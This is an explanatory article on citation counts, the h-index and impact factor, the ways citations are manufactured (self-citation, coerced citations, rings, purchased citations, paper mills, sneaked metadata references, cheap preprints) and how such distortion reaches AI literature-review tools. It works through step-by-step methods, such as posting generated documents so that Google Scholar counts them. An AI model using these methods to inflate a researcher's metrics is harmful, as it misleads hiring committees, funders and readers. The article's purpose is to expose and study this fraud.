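# Gamed citation metrics and automated literature review

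## What do citation metrics measure, and how does an AI tool review the literature?

Citation metrics are numbers that summarise how often scholarly documents refer to one another. Universities use them in hiring and promotion, and funders use them in awarding grants. They are also stored in the databases that researchers search for papers and in those behind AI research assistants, which are tools that find papers with a search system and use a language model to select and summarise them. People can raise a citation count without doing better research, most crudely by buying citations, and they can get weak documents into the databases. How far this distorts the reviews that AI tools write depends on what the metrics measure and where they enter the tool's process.

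### What a citation count records

A citation is a reference from one document to an earlier one, usually given both in the text and in the list at the end. A paper's citation count is the number of documents in a database that list it among their references, so the count can differ between databases. A self-citation is a citation between two papers that share an author. Most self-citations are innocent, since researchers build on their own earlier work.

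The case for treating the citation count as a sign of worth goes back to the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who held that scientists cite mainly to give their peers credit. If that were their only reason, the count would show how often a paper had proved useful. In *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019) also describe a rival theory, that authors cite to persuade, because a reference to a respected paper makes a claim harder to attack. Authors also cite to disagree, though it is hard to establish how often. Of two small studies in Tahamtan and Bornmann's review, one found that 3.4% of 496 passages citing a paper popular in management research were critical, while the other put 30% of 345 passages from engineering journals in its "criticize" class. Authors also cite from habit, copying a reference from somebody else's list or from their own last paper, and citations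 made for any of these reasons count equally.

Bornmann and Leibel (2025), in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, collect estimates of how many citations give credit in Merton's sense. In some studies, up to half of citations are perfunctory, meaning that the cited work contributed nothing of substance to the citing paper, and up to 40% serve to persuade. The most direct figure comes from Teplitskiy and colleagues, who surveyed 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 randomly chosen citations. Respondents said that 54% of the cited works had little or no influence on them. Some citations are also mistaken, for example when the source does not support the sentence that cites it. Most studies of accuracy find errors in 10% to 20% of citations.

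Citation counts still have some value despite these findings. Bornmann and Daniel (2008), in *What do citation counts measure?*, warned that studies of citing motives vary widely in design and are hard to replicate. They also pointed to evidence that these motives are not random enough to make citations useless as a measure of impact. Idiosyncratic reasons for citing may also average out over enough citations.

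The best test of that argument so far is *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had rare access to the provisional scores that Britain's national research assessment gave to individual journal articles. At least two subject experts had scored each article for originality, significance and rigour. The researchers compared the scores of 87,739 articles with their citation counts, adjusted for field and year. The correlation was positive in all 34 fields and ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. No field had a citation level above which every article was excellent.

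British academics had submitted their better work, and about 84% of the articles supplied to the researchers had one of the top two grades. That narrow range probably weakens the correlations. It also makes the data little help in judging how well citations separate sound papers from worthless ones. In 11 of the panels, experts who disagreed could consult citation data, so their scores were not fully independent of the counts. Studies that compare whole departments report much stronger correlations, as high as 0.9 for psychology, because averaging over many papers reduces the noise. But a literature review has to judge papers one at a time, and citation counts are least reliable for single papers. They measure attention, which depends on quality and several other things.

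### The h-index and the impact factor

Committees often want a number for a person rather than a paper. The usual one is the h-index, which the physicist Hirsch proposed in 2005 in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*. It is the largest number h such that an author has h papers with at least h citations each. If an author's five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations, h is 4, because four papers have at least 4 citations but only three have at least 5.

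Hirsch defended the index by arguing that a few highly cited papers cannot inflate it. If the top paper in the example went from 10 citations to 1,000, h would still be 4. But three more citations, one to the fourth paper and two to the fifth, would raise h to 5. Hirsch recognized this weakness, writing that self-citations affect h less than a total count because most go to papers where they make no difference, but that scientists who wanted to raise their h would naturally target the papers just below the cutoff. In the same article, Hirsch suggested approximate career thresholds for physicists at major research universities, an h of 10 to 12 for tenure and 18 for a full professorship, and warned that no single number gives more than a rough picture of a scientist.

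For journals the usual number is the impact factor, a journal's average citations per recent article, which the analytics company Clarivate computes every year. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) gives the formula, here for 2025:

impact factor = (citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024) ÷ (number of articles and reviews it published in 2023 and 2024)

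The impact factor's numerator includes citations to editorials, but its denominator doesn't include the editorials themselves. Clarivate now excludes citations to and from retracted papers, and its worked example shows that losing a few citations can matter much more to a small journal. A journal with 10 articles and 10 citations falls from an impact factor of 1.0 to 0.8 when it loses two citations, while a journal with 1,015 articles and 4,810 citations can lose four and stay at 4.7. Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher devised the measure to help choose journals for an index. Because it is an average over a whole journal, it is a poor guide to any one article.

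### How a document gets into an index

A citation counts only if the citing document is in the index, so the index's entry rules determine whose references are counted. A curated index selects which journals and proceedings it covers. The two best known are Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier, and Clarivate's Web of Science. Elsevier's *Content policy and selection* requires a journal in Scopus to publish peer-reviewed work on a regular schedule, with English abstracts and a public statement on ethics. A board of outside experts then reviews the journal's editorial policy, content and standing. According to Clarivate's *Journal evaluation process and selection criteria*, in-house editors assess journals for Web of Science against 24 quality criteria and use four more, based mainly on citations, to select journals for the most selective lists.

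In both cases people judge the journal, and the index then adds its papers without refereeing each one. When judging a journal, the Scopus board considers how often other documents in Scopus cite its articles. If Scopus later drops the journal, the papers already indexed normally stay.

A crawled index, of which Google Scholar is the main example, includes whatever looks like a scholarly document. Google Scholar's *Search Help* answers a question about which journals it covers with "we index papers, not journals". Its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* advise individual authors to put a PDF on a website, with the title in large type at the top, the authors' names below it and a section headed "References" at the end. Search robots should normally find the paper within several weeks. Software extracts the references, and nobody enters or corrects them by hand.

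This openness brings in dissertations, reports and work from little-known publishers that a curated index would miss. It also brings in papers whose authors appear to have used ChatGPT without saying so. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* reports 139 such papers, found by searching for stock phrases that ChatGPT produces, such as "as of my last knowledge update". They appeared among ordinary results, and users had no way to restrict a search to peer-reviewed work. Nineteen of the 139 came from journals in curated or similar indexes, so selecting by journal does not keep out all such papers.

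Many AI tools search open databases, which outside software can query for free or at low cost. One of these, OpenAlex, collects records from roughly 7,000 repositories and from registries such as Crossref, where publishers register permanent identifiers (DOIs) for their articles. OpenAlex's *Getting indexed* says that journals with registered DOIs need not submit anything further. A repository record that matches no known paper becomes a new entry, as OpenAlex's *Repositories* explains. Software then extracts reference lists from the records and from open PDFs and matches them to other entries to produce citation counts, according to OpenAlex's *How it's built*. Another open database, Semantic Scholar, comes from the research institute Ai2 and holds over 200 million papers from publishers, data providers and web crawls, according to *About Semantic Scholar*. Both databases have requirements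 for including a document that are closer to Google Scholar's than to Scopus's.

A preprint is a paper posted online before, or without, peer review. Servers such as arXiv, which physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists use heavily, screen submissions for subject, form and obvious unsuitability, but do not send them to referees to check whether the argument or the data are sound. Scopus lists preprints from selected servers but excludes them from its citation counts and h-indices. OpenAlex includes arXiv among its sources, so a citation in a preprint can raise a paper's count in OpenAlex but not in Scopus.

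### From question to review

If someone asks an AI research assistant whether creatine improves memory in older adults, its language model first turns the question into search queries. It might add "cognition" or "ageing" to find papers that use different terms.

The tool then searches a database by comparing the queries with the papers' titles, abstracts or full texts. It may match words, or it may convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and return the texts closest to the query. Elicit, a widely used assistant, searches about 138 million papers from Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and the medical database PubMed. Some systems also follow citations. The one in *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) starts from a few seed papers, follows their reference lists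 backward and "Cited by" links forward, and stops when more than 90% of the papers it finds are already in its collection. The backward search can reach only papers that somebody has cited, but the forward search can reach any indexed paper whose authors cited the right earlier papers.

Retrieval has to be fast, so it is rough, and it can return hundreds of candidates. Reranking scores these candidates a second time and reorders them. A slower, more accurate model may score each one against the question, and the designers can include other information, such as the date or, in some tools, the citation count. Only the papers near the top go on to the next stage.

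The language model then reads the remaining papers, but it may not have their full text. The assistant in *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant* keeps only the abstract when a paper is behind a paywall. The AI features in Scopus never use full texts, only abstracts, titles, keywords and counts of references and citations. An abstract contains a paper's conclusions and very little of the evidence for them.

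In the last stage, synthesis, the model writes an answer with references, choosing which findings to state flatly, which to qualify and how to handle disagreements between papers. It can use only the papers that passed the earlier stages, so if a careful trial of creatine ranked 200th in the reranking, the answer will not mention it. A deep research agent, an assistant that plans, searches and reads over many steps before writing a report, has more chances to find the missing trial. But it bases later searches on what it has already read, so a bad early choice can affect those searches too.

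### Why every reviewer needs a shortcut

A broad question may match thousands of papers, though Google Scholar shows at most 1,000 per search. Human experts cannot read that many carefully. In the British assessment, each expert had about 370 pieces of work to score in roughly a year, on top of a normal job. Thelwall and colleagues concluded that this workload seemed to rule out assessing each piece in detail.

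A language model reads far faster than a person, but every page still takes computing time, and a model can take in only so much text at once. Faster reading also doesn't solve the harder problem, which is that a paper's text does not usually reveal whether the authors ran the experiment they describe, or whether another laboratory has since failed to repeat it. To learn that, a reviewer needs information from outside the paper. The easiest kind to get is the authority signal, which is information about a paper's standing rather than its content, such as its venue, its citations, and its authors' h-indices and affiliations. The citation count is the most convenient of these. It is a single number already in the database, and on the British evidence it is somewhat better than nothing.

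Most citations to the papers behind that evidence probably arose in the ordinary way. Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Why Citations Are Moribund* (Woelert, 2026), an opinion piece, calls citations a prime example. Citation counts loosely track quality because good work is one of the things that lead people to cite. Anyone who obtains citations by another route raises the count without improving the work, and nobody can tell the difference from the number alone. An experienced researcher may know that a certain journal publishes anything, but someone reading an AI-written review sees only the papers that were selected and seldom learns why they were chosen over others.

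## How are citations manufactured?

The simplest way to manufacture a citation is to cite oneself. The other methods all involve someone else, which makes them harder for outsiders to detect, and the best-hidden method leaves no trace in the paper.

### Self-citation

Authors who cite their own earlier papers raise those papers' citation counts and their own total, without needing anyone else to agree. As Hirsch foresaw, they can also raise their h-index by choosing papers just below the cutoff. Elsevier's advice to editors, *Top tips on identifying citation misconduct*, treats heavy self-citation as either the work of an inexperienced researcher trying to get ahead or a warning of something more serious. The two are hard to tell apart because, as *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (Ibrahim, Liu et al., 2024) points out, an outsider cannot know for certain why a reference is there.

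To test self-citation alone, the same researchers invented an author at a made-up university, had ChatGPT write 20 papers on "fake news" in that author's name, and posted them as preprints. The papers cited only the author's own work. Google Scholar listed the author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, one more than Hirsch suggested for a full professor of physics. Twenty papers would collect those totals if each cited the other 19 (20 × 19 = 380).

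Self-citation is also the easiest method to undo. Databases list the authors on each paper, so anyone with access can subtract citations where the citing and cited papers share an author's name. The invented author would then have no citations left. Citations that remain after this subtraction have to come from other people's papers.

### Citations demanded by reviewers and editors

Reviewers can use peer review to get citations from strangers, a practice researchers call coercive citation. An author whose paper is under review normally has to answer every reviewer comment, and a reviewer can use a comment to ask for references to their own work. The author wants the paper accepted and can easily add a reference. Doing so raises the reviewer's citation count and perhaps their h-index.

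Oviedo-García, Aquarius and Bishop (2026), in *Gaming the peer review system*, traced a network of reviewers in gynaecological oncology who requested citations to the network's own papers. They started from one review that combined stock phrases with a request to cite particular papers, then searched the web for the same phrases and found 195 reviews, covering 170 articles. Of these reviews, 186 suggested papers co-authored by a member of the network, and requested citations appeared in 142 of the articles. Both the stock phrases and the citation requests were rare in 59 reviews of the same articles by other people, so the requests were not simply normal practice in the field.

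A reviewer who sends near-identical comments about different articles has probably not thought much about what each one needs, even if some of the suggested papers are relevant. It is unclear how common such networks are, because the researchers could find only reviews that were visible to a search engine, and many journals keep their reviews confidential.

Five members of the network also had editorial roles. Editors decide whether to publish, so their requests carry more weight than a reviewer's, and they may also want citations for the journal. Suppose a journal published 100 articles in the past two years and they received 200 citations this year, for an impact factor of 2.0. If the editor gets authors to add two references to those earlier articles in each of this year's 50 articles, the journal gains 100 citations and its impact factor rises to 3.0. Editors have also sought citations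 to their own work. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a measure of suspicious citation patterns on four scientists already involved in public scandals, one of whom had repeatedly manipulated peer review as an editor to gain citations.

### Citation rings

Authors or journals can also form a citation ring, in which they agree to cite one another to raise their citation counts. A small ring is enough to produce a respectable h-index.

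Take five authors who never write together and who each have at least eight earlier papers. Each writes two papers a year, and every new paper cites the same eight papers by each of the other four members, which makes 32 references. After one year:

new citations to each of a member's eight papers = 4 other members × 2 papers = 8

new citations to each member = 8 papers × 8 citations = 64

Each member now has eight papers with at least eight citations each, and therefore an h-index of at least 8, without any self-citation. If the 40 cited papers were among 200 articles that one journal published in the previous two years, the ring's 320 citations would also add 1.6 to that journal's impact factor.

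The ring adds less to each member's h-index in the second year. If the members go on citing the same eight papers, each paper will have 16 new citations, but the ring alone still gives an h of 8 because there are only eight papers. An h of n takes at least n × n citations, so doubling h takes four times as many. To reach 16 after two years, the members would have had to cite sixteen papers by each partner from the start, which means 64 references per paper for the ring alone. Long reference lists in which the same few names recur are more likely to attract attention.

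A reference list of ordinary length has room for these 32 references as well as genuine ones, and colleagues in a small field often cite each other. But the example is unusual because each paper cites each partner eight times. Ibrahim and colleagues found that even among 1,016 authors whose citations had suddenly jumped, a paper citing one of them seldom cited more than three of that author's works. However, the researchers investigated further only where a single paper cited an author at least 18 times, so they would have missed this ring.

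A ring can also use peer review to get outsiders to cite its papers. *Uncovering a “citation ring”* (Fisch, 2026) describes an alleged case from 2026. Retraction Watch, a blog that reports on scientific misconduct, wrote that a computer scientist had built up a network of more than 1,000 co-authors. The scientist had published over 440 articles in ten years, including one every four days in 2023, and by 2025 the articles had more than 23,000 citations, or about 50 each. Oviedo-García, who also worked on the oncology study, examined the information publishers release about who edited each article. By this account, the scientist and the co-authors served journals as editors and reviewers, passed review assignments to one another, and insisted that the authors they reviewed cite the group's work.

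The scientist told Retraction Watch that they "categorically deny any behind the scenes coordination, pressure, or exchange regarding citations" and that they understood why it might look concerning. An anonymous commenter on the blog objected to singling out one researcher when the publishers' whole system had failed. Records of who handled which paper can show that members of a group kept reviewing for each other, but not what they agreed in private. Fisch does not estimate how many of the 23,000 citations came from such requests, and somebody with that many co-authors and papers would collect many citations anyway.

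If the allegation is right, subtracting self-citations or searching for pairs of authors who cite each other would miss most of the citations the ring gained. The authors who added those citations did not have to belong to the ring or be cited by its members in return.

### Buying citations

A citation ring requires partners who trust one another and a year or more of work, while a citation mill, a service that sells citations, requires only a payment. There had been reports of emails offering money for citations, but nobody had established whether the offers were real until Ibrahim and colleagues bought some citations for a study whose journal version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025.

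The researchers collected about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles, starting from their own and following the lists of co-authors. They kept authors with at least 200 citations and 10 publications whose citations rose tenfold in one year, with that increase making up at least a quarter of their total. This left 1,016 authors, 114 of whom had been cited 18 or more times by a single paper. The researchers then picked five of the most extreme cases and matched each with an author who had a similar field, career length, output and citation count.

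The ten papers that cited one of the five authors most each listed the same 45 works. No matched author received more than 15 references from any one paper. In their peak year, the five had on average 96% fewer citations in Scopus than in Google Scholar, compared with 43% fewer for the matched authors, so most of the suspicious citations came from documents that Scopus did not cover. The researchers also found a three-page, double-spaced paper with more than 200 references, 167 of them to one person who was not one of its authors. Another scientist received 45 citations from each of 45 papers in a single year, 2,025 in total. If those papers all cited the same 45 works, that is enough for an h-index of 45.

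The researchers found a seller through a ResearchGate account that hosted many of the papers citing one of the five. The account led them to a website advertising an "H-index & Citations Booster". Posing as their invented author, they contacted the seller, who offered 50 citations for $300 or 100 for $500. The seller said the citations would come from some of 22 peer-reviewed journals, 14 of them in Scopus, with impact factors of up to 4.79, and that some of the journals belonged to well-known publishers such as Springer and Elsevier. The researchers paid $300 and supplied ten of the ChatGPT papers to be cited.

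The seller had promised delivery within 45 days. Four papers containing the citations appeared on Google Scholar after 33 days and a fifth after 40. Together the five papers contained fifty citations, an average of ten each, which matches the number of papers supplied to be cited. Four of the five discussed the politics of fake news but appeared consecutively in a special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. That issue also had articles on family policy and Islamic psychology.

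Real authors benefited as well as the invented one. One received the same 23 citations from three of the five papers, and another the same 18 from all five. This suggests that the seller fills orders in batches, putting several customers' references into each paper. When the researchers checked everything the journal published in the first half of 2023, they found 11 authors whom several papers each cited at least ten times. Eight papers cited the same 33 works by one of these authors, a total of 264 citations.

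An author with ten uncited papers would need 100 citations to reach an h of 10, the bottom of Hirsch's range for tenure. At the bulk price of $5 each, they would cost $500. But only the one purchase is certain, and it is little evidence of how many people buy citations. The researchers chose the five authors because they were extreme, and collected profiles by following co-authors, which does not produce a random sample. They also acknowledge that nobody can tell from the pattern of citations alone that someone paid for one.

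*Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes five accounts that uploaded 2,988 papers to ResearchGate, a networking site where researchers can upload papers without review. One of the researchers had found a paper on Google Scholar that falsely carried their name, with co-authors who did not exist at the institutions given, and tracing its origin led to the accounts. The researchers estimate that roughly 1,000 of the uploaded papers served to boost citations and that most of the others made the accounts look credible. Some of these others appear to be real papers that the accounts uploaded again to claim co-authorship.

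The uploads included 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. These groups accounted for 22 of one cited author's 27 citations on ResearchGate, and 224 of a better-known author's 436. The researchers captured only about a quarter of the references, so some of the lists that looked identical may differ in the rest. They noted that limited reference data also produced many matching lists among the physics papers they used for comparison, though mostly in very small groups. The large groups on ResearchGate are harder to explain by missing references.

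A person who appears in such a list has not necessarily paid. Erdoğan and colleagues think the accounts add references to uninvolved authors as cover. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* reports that one researcher asked a server to remove a preprint that cited their work many times for no apparent reason. The researcher said the practice was harmful to their reputation. Two of the people who investigated the network accept that someone could use fake citations to discredit a colleague.

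### Paper mills that cite their own products

Papers that carry bought citations are often obviously rubbish to anyone who opens them. Paper mills, businesses that produce and sell fake or worthless papers, need theirs to pass as real research because the customer is paying for publication in a proper journal. A mill can also use each year's papers to cite the ones it sold earlier. If it sells 100 papers a year and each cites ten from the previous year, the earlier papers receive 1,000 citations, an average of ten each, without anyone having to find a citation seller. This raises the customers' citation counts and the impact factors of the journals that published the earlier papers.

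Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), and colleagues looked for this pattern in cancer research. They examined 33,159 papers published from 2012 to 2023 in 20 high-impact molecular oncology journals, according to 许 (2026), whose article *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大* appeared in the newspaper *China Science Daily* when the study was a preprint. The language model BERT scored each paper for its resemblance to retracted paper-mill products. It flagged 4,085 papers (12.3%), including some in every journal except *Nature Cancer*, which suggests that mills don't sell only to weak journals.

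Other papers cited the flagged papers up to twice as often as the unflagged ones. The gap was widest in the first few years after publication, which include the years that count towards an impact factor. The flagged papers also tended to cite other flagged papers, and for two journals, *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*, 57% of citations came from flagged papers. Barnett's team built its own version of the impact factor, a two-year citation rate, and estimated that paper-mill articles may have raised the second journal's rate by 10% to 21% a year. A true rate of 10 would then have appeared as 11 to 12.1. BioMed Central, which publishes both journals, said it was reviewing the findings and would not comment on the impact factors until it had finished.

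Adam Day, whose company Clear Skies provides data services to publishers, objected that earlier work had found that BERT flags some genuine papers as fake, and that nobody knows how much these false positives affected the results. Barnett replied that the 4,085 papers may well include some genuine research, but that with so many papers this would not change the overall trend.

Barnett is right if the classifier flags genuine papers more or less at random. In that case the true gap is probably wider than the measured one, because genuine papers in the flagged group pull its average towards that of the rest. But systematic errors could bias the comparison, and a larger sample would not remove them. The classifier compares titles and abstracts with those of retracted papers. Paper mills reuse certain topics and formulas, so it may also flag genuine papers on the same topics. If those topics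 were fashionable, genuine papers on them would be cited more than average and would cite one another without any manipulation.

Two findings make that explanation less likely. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) covers the journal version of the study, which reports that the flagged papers received 50% to 100% more citations within one to three years but had fewer readers and fewer online visits. A fashionable topic should attract readers as well as citations. In the classifier's own test, *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, the model also flagged many papers in which other researchers had already found wrong gene sequences or misidentified cell lines, although it had no access to that information. It therefore detects something about bad papers beyond their subject. That does not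 prove that a mill wrote any given flagged paper, and QUT's own announcement, *Suspicious citation numbers are a red flag for research paper mill slop*, describes the manipulation only as "likely".

The cancer figures may not hold for other fields. *Beyond genuine collaboration*, a 2026 article on co-authorship, gives a range of 3% to 15% for suspected paper-mill products in biomedicine, depending on the field and how strict the criteria are. It also cites an estimate that about 0.15% of systematic reviews published from 2013 to 2024 directly cite a retracted paper-mill article. That is somewhat reassuring, but the estimate doesn't count citations to fake papers that haven't been retracted.

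Mills also offer citations to journals. *Fake publications in biomedical science* reproduces an offer that a mill emailed to the editor of a biomedical journal in 2022. The mill proposed to cite the journal in its papers, which would raise the impact factor, if the editor would speed up publication. It would also pay the editor $1,000 times the impact factor for each accepted article, or $2,360 at an impact factor of 2.36, so the mill's citations would have raised the editor's fee too. The editor replied and recorded a video meeting with the mill to document how the business worked.

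### References missing from the text

Readers of a paper from a mill can see what it cites and ask why, but this is harder when a reference appears only in the list at the end, since few people check the list against the text. Of the 50 papers that Ibrahim and colleagues examined for their five suspicious authors, 18 listed the author's work but never mentioned it in the text. One was two pages long, with a single reference in the text and 29 references to the author in the bibliography. Of the five papers that carried the purchased citations, two mentioned none of their listed references in the text, and the other three left out 90%, 73% and 69% of theirs. The references still counted because the software that counts them works from the list alone.

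Citations can also be added to an article's metadata without appearing in the article itself. When a publisher registers an article with Crossref, it sends a metadata file that can include the reference list, which databases such as OpenAlex use to count citations. Someone who prepares this file can add extra references, which raises the cited papers' counts in every database that relies on the record. Readers cannot detect the additions from the article alone.

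In 2024, Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues documented "sneaked references", which are added to an article's registered reference list but do not appear in the published article. In three journals from one publisher, at least 9% of the references they examined were sneaked, and most of these benefited two authors. The method requires access to a publisher's records, so far fewer people can use it than can cite themselves or pay a citation mill. Readers can't detect the additions from the article alone. They have to compare it with the registered list, which someone looking at a citation count has no particular reason to do. A database that extracts references from the article's PDF will not pick up the additions, so its count may be lower.

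### Why people do it

Ibrahim and colleagues emailed more than 30,000 academics at ten of the world's highest-ranked universities to ask how much citations matter, and received 574 replies. Most respondents said they consider citations when hiring or promoting, and of those, over 60% get the numbers from Google Scholar. Fewer than 2% of the academics replied, and those who did may care more about citations than their colleagues do. The universities are also unusual in how much time and expertise they have for judging candidates. Even so, many respondents rely on Google Scholar, where the researchers' invented author had an h-index of 19.

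Departments may also press their staff to produce more citations, because university rankings use them. In *Behind China’s retractions, a paper-mill economy built on incentives*, Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, tells Sami that the paper-mill trade is "literally organized crime". He also finds it unsurprising that people behave badly when their whole career depends on how often they publish, in which journals, and how often others cite them. Agarwal and Konana (2026), in *Publish and Perish*, argue that business schools have taken this furthest, because their rankings count papers in top journals and their researchers, unlike engineers or medical scientists, often don't need to convince an outside funder that the work is worth doing.

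Most of those involved benefit. The customer gets a better record, the mill gets paid, and the journal's impact factor and the university's ranking go up. Honest competitors lose out, as do readers, who rarely know that a particular count is false. Agarwal and Konana note that customers face a growing risk because indexes have begun to drop compromised journals, which can erase a researcher's citations overnight. This depends on the index, since Scopus normally keeps a dropped journal's old papers and their references.

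## How do preprints and open indexes turn cheap documents into impact?

Coerced and traded citations require other people's papers, but an author can also gain citations alone by posting documents that cite their own work on a preprint server or a networking site such as ResearchGate. Crawled indexes such as Google Scholar include these documents, along with everything else that looks scholarly, and count the references in them.

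### From a batch of documents to an h-index

Someone writes or generates a batch of documents and puts the beneficiary's papers in each reference list. They upload the batch, often under invented names so that the references don't show up as self-citations. The index's crawler finds the files some weeks later, and each paper listed gains one citation per document without a referee having to approve anything.

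Take an author with ten papers that have two citations each, and therefore an h-index of 2. Ten posted documents each cite all ten papers:

new citations = 10 documents × 10 papers = 100

citations per paper = 2 + 10 = 12

All ten papers now have at least ten citations, so h is 10. Eight documents would have been enough. An eleventh document would add ten citations to the total but leave h at 10, because the author has only ten papers. To raise h further, the author needs more papers. The posted documents can also count as papers if they carry the author's name, as the 20 preprints by Ibrahim and colleagues' invented author did. The citation mill in that study charged $500 for 100 citations, which an author can get for free by posting ten documents.

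### Three experiments

In 2010 Cyril Labbé made an invented researcher called Ike Antkare look like one of the most productive scientists in history. In *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics*, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2012) wanted to show that real researchers could inflate their records without technical skill. They invented an author, pasted together text from their research group's website, ran it through Google Translate and split it into six documents, all in less than half a day. Each document cited the same 129 papers by members of the group, so they expected to gain 774 citations (6 × 129). They put the files on a simple web page at the University of Granada on 17 April 2012, and on 12 May Google Scholar indexed them and added the citations.

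The three experimenters' own profiles changed as follows:

| Researcher | Citations before | Citations after | h-index before | h-index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delgado López-Cózar | 862 | 1,297 | 15 | 17 |
| Torres-Salinas | 227 | 409 | 9 | 11 |
| Robinson-García | 4 | 29 | 1 | 4 |

For the two established researchers, the h-index was inflated much less than the citation totals, as Hirsch had argued it would be. Six documents can add at most six citations to any one paper, so they raise h only through papers that were already close to the cutoff. Delgado López-Cózar's 435 new citations went to about 70 papers, most of which made no difference to h. Junior researchers' h-indexes are easier to inflate. Robinson-García's 25 new citations imply about four papers on the list, and six citations each were enough to make all of them count toward h.

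The researchers also calculated how the citations would affect two Spanish journals in Google's ranking of journals by h-index. They found that the h-index of *El Profesional de la Información* would rise from 12 to 19, moving it from 20th to 5th among Spanish-language journals. The figure of 19 is too high, because it requires 19 papers with at least 19 citations each, and a paper that had 12 or fewer before the experiment could have no more than 18 after it. They seem to have added the seven papers that would newly pass 12 citations to the old h-index of 12. Their result for the other journal shows how much a small rise can change a ranking. Many journals shared its h-index of 9, so a rise to 10 would have moved it from 74th to 54th.

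The researchers deleted the files on 17 May, but the citations were still there twelve days later. One of them described Google's response in a comment on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. Two days after the researchers put their manuscript online, Google removed the invented author and temporarily took down most of the cited researchers' profiles. The profiles came back within days without the fake citations, though citations from an earlier trial document remained until mid-August. Google never contacted the group.

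Twelve years later, Richardson (2024), in *Engineering the world’s highest cited cat, Larry*, copied a method that a paper mill was already selling. The mill's advertisement showed "before" and "after" screenshots for 18 apparent customers, who seemed to have bought 50 to 500 citations each. Most of the customers Richardson could trace got their citations from papers by authors such as "Pythagoras" and "Galileo". The papers had plausible abstracts followed by nonsense from Mathgen, a program that generates fake mathematics papers. Someone had uploaded them to ResearchGate and later deleted them, but Google Scholar had kept the papers and their citations.

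Richardson and a fellow investigator, Nick Wise, used Mathgen to make 12 papers credited to Larry, a cat belonging to Richardson's grandmother. They made 12 more papers that each cited all of Larry's, which should have given him 144 citations and an h-index of 12. Google Scholar took about two weeks to index them and missed the citations for one paper, so Larry ended up with 132 citations and an h-index of 11. The manual work took about an hour. Richardson created a Northwestern University email alias for Larry, since ResearchGate accepted an academic address as proof of identity. The site lets users upload only papers they have written, so Richardson added Larry to the author lists by hand.

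A week after Larry's citations appeared, Google Scholar removed his papers and the papers citing them. It left up the fake papers that cited the mill's customers, so it cleaned up only the case that had attracted publicity.

Al-Sinani and Mitchell (2025) provide thinner evidence in *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation*. They work on the use of AI in ethical hacking, and had been getting Google Scholar alerts for papers that looked relevant but contained no experiments. Many were dated February 2025, had nearly identical reference lists and came in consecutively numbered files. To test whether such papers could raise citation counts, they had ChatGPT write one on digital forensics, labelled it as an experiment on the title page and at the end, and uploaded it to ResearchGate under invented names. The site required an author with an existing profile, but accepted the paper after they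 added another invented author with the uploader's surname.

The test paper cited at least three of the suspect papers, and their citation counts on ResearchGate rose within 24 hours. It is hard to be sure why, because there was only one test paper and no comparison group. If whoever made the suspect papers was still producing more, some of the new citations may have come from those. But ResearchGate did accept a paper openly labelled as machine-written, and the paper was still online when Al-Sinani and Mitchell wrote up the result.

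All three experiments measured counts on Google Scholar or ResearchGate, and none checked OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar, the open databases that many AI tools search. ResearchGate gives documents DOIs, so documents like these could plausibly get into OpenAlex. The experiments did not test how many of their references OpenAlex would then count.

### Suspected cases

Retraction Watch's *How to juice your Google Scholar h-index, preprint by preprint* describes an electrical engineer whose yearly citations rose from around 100 in 2023 to 629 in 2024. Over two days in 2024, ten short documents by the engineer appeared on TechRxiv, a preprint server run by the engineering association IEEE. Five of them had 37 references each, all to the engineer's own papers, for a total of 185 self-citations. In the other five, nearly two-thirds of the references were to the engineer's work. The engineer did not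 answer Retraction Watch's emails about the allegations, and the engineer's Google Scholar profile disappeared the day the first email arrived.

David Robert Grimes, who investigates cases for Retraction Watch, had already downloaded the data in September 2025 and recomputed the h-index:

| Citations included | h-index |
|---|---|
| Everything in Google Scholar | 19 |
| Without self-citations | 13 |
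| Without sources that have little or no peer review | 12 |
| Without either | 9 |

The two exclusions overlap, since a self-citation in a preprint falls under both, and together they remove just over half of the index. Excluding self-citations is fairly uncontroversial. The other exclusion is cruder because Grimes also removed conference proceedings, and a commenter objected that conferences are the hardest venues to get into in computer science and neighbouring fields. A few months later, the engineer's h-index on Scopus, which doesn't count preprints, was 14. That is probably a better guide to what a more selective index would have shown, although it still includes self-citations.

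The documents in another case were better disguised. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, followed a citation alert to a paper on SSRN, a preprint server owned by Elsevier. The paper was a reworded preprint that O'Brien had written with two colleagues. Its six listed authors did not exist, though three had the same affiliations as the real team, and many of its references were unrelated to the subject.

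Retraction Watch reports that the team found 15 fake papers on SSRN that cited the same conference paper by one researcher. That paper had 91 citations at the time, all but four from preprint servers. Grischa Liebel, one of O'Brien's co-authors, opened every arXiv article that supposedly cited it and could not find the reference in any of them. It isn't clear how those citations came to be counted.

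A reworded copy of a real paper reads more like research than generated nonsense does, because most of its content is research. According to a commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen, Google Scholar groups copies of a paper that have the same title, so a copy with a new title is more likely to count as a separate citing document. Liebel could still trace the SSRN papers to their originals by searching for distinctive terms that a language model would be unlikely to change.

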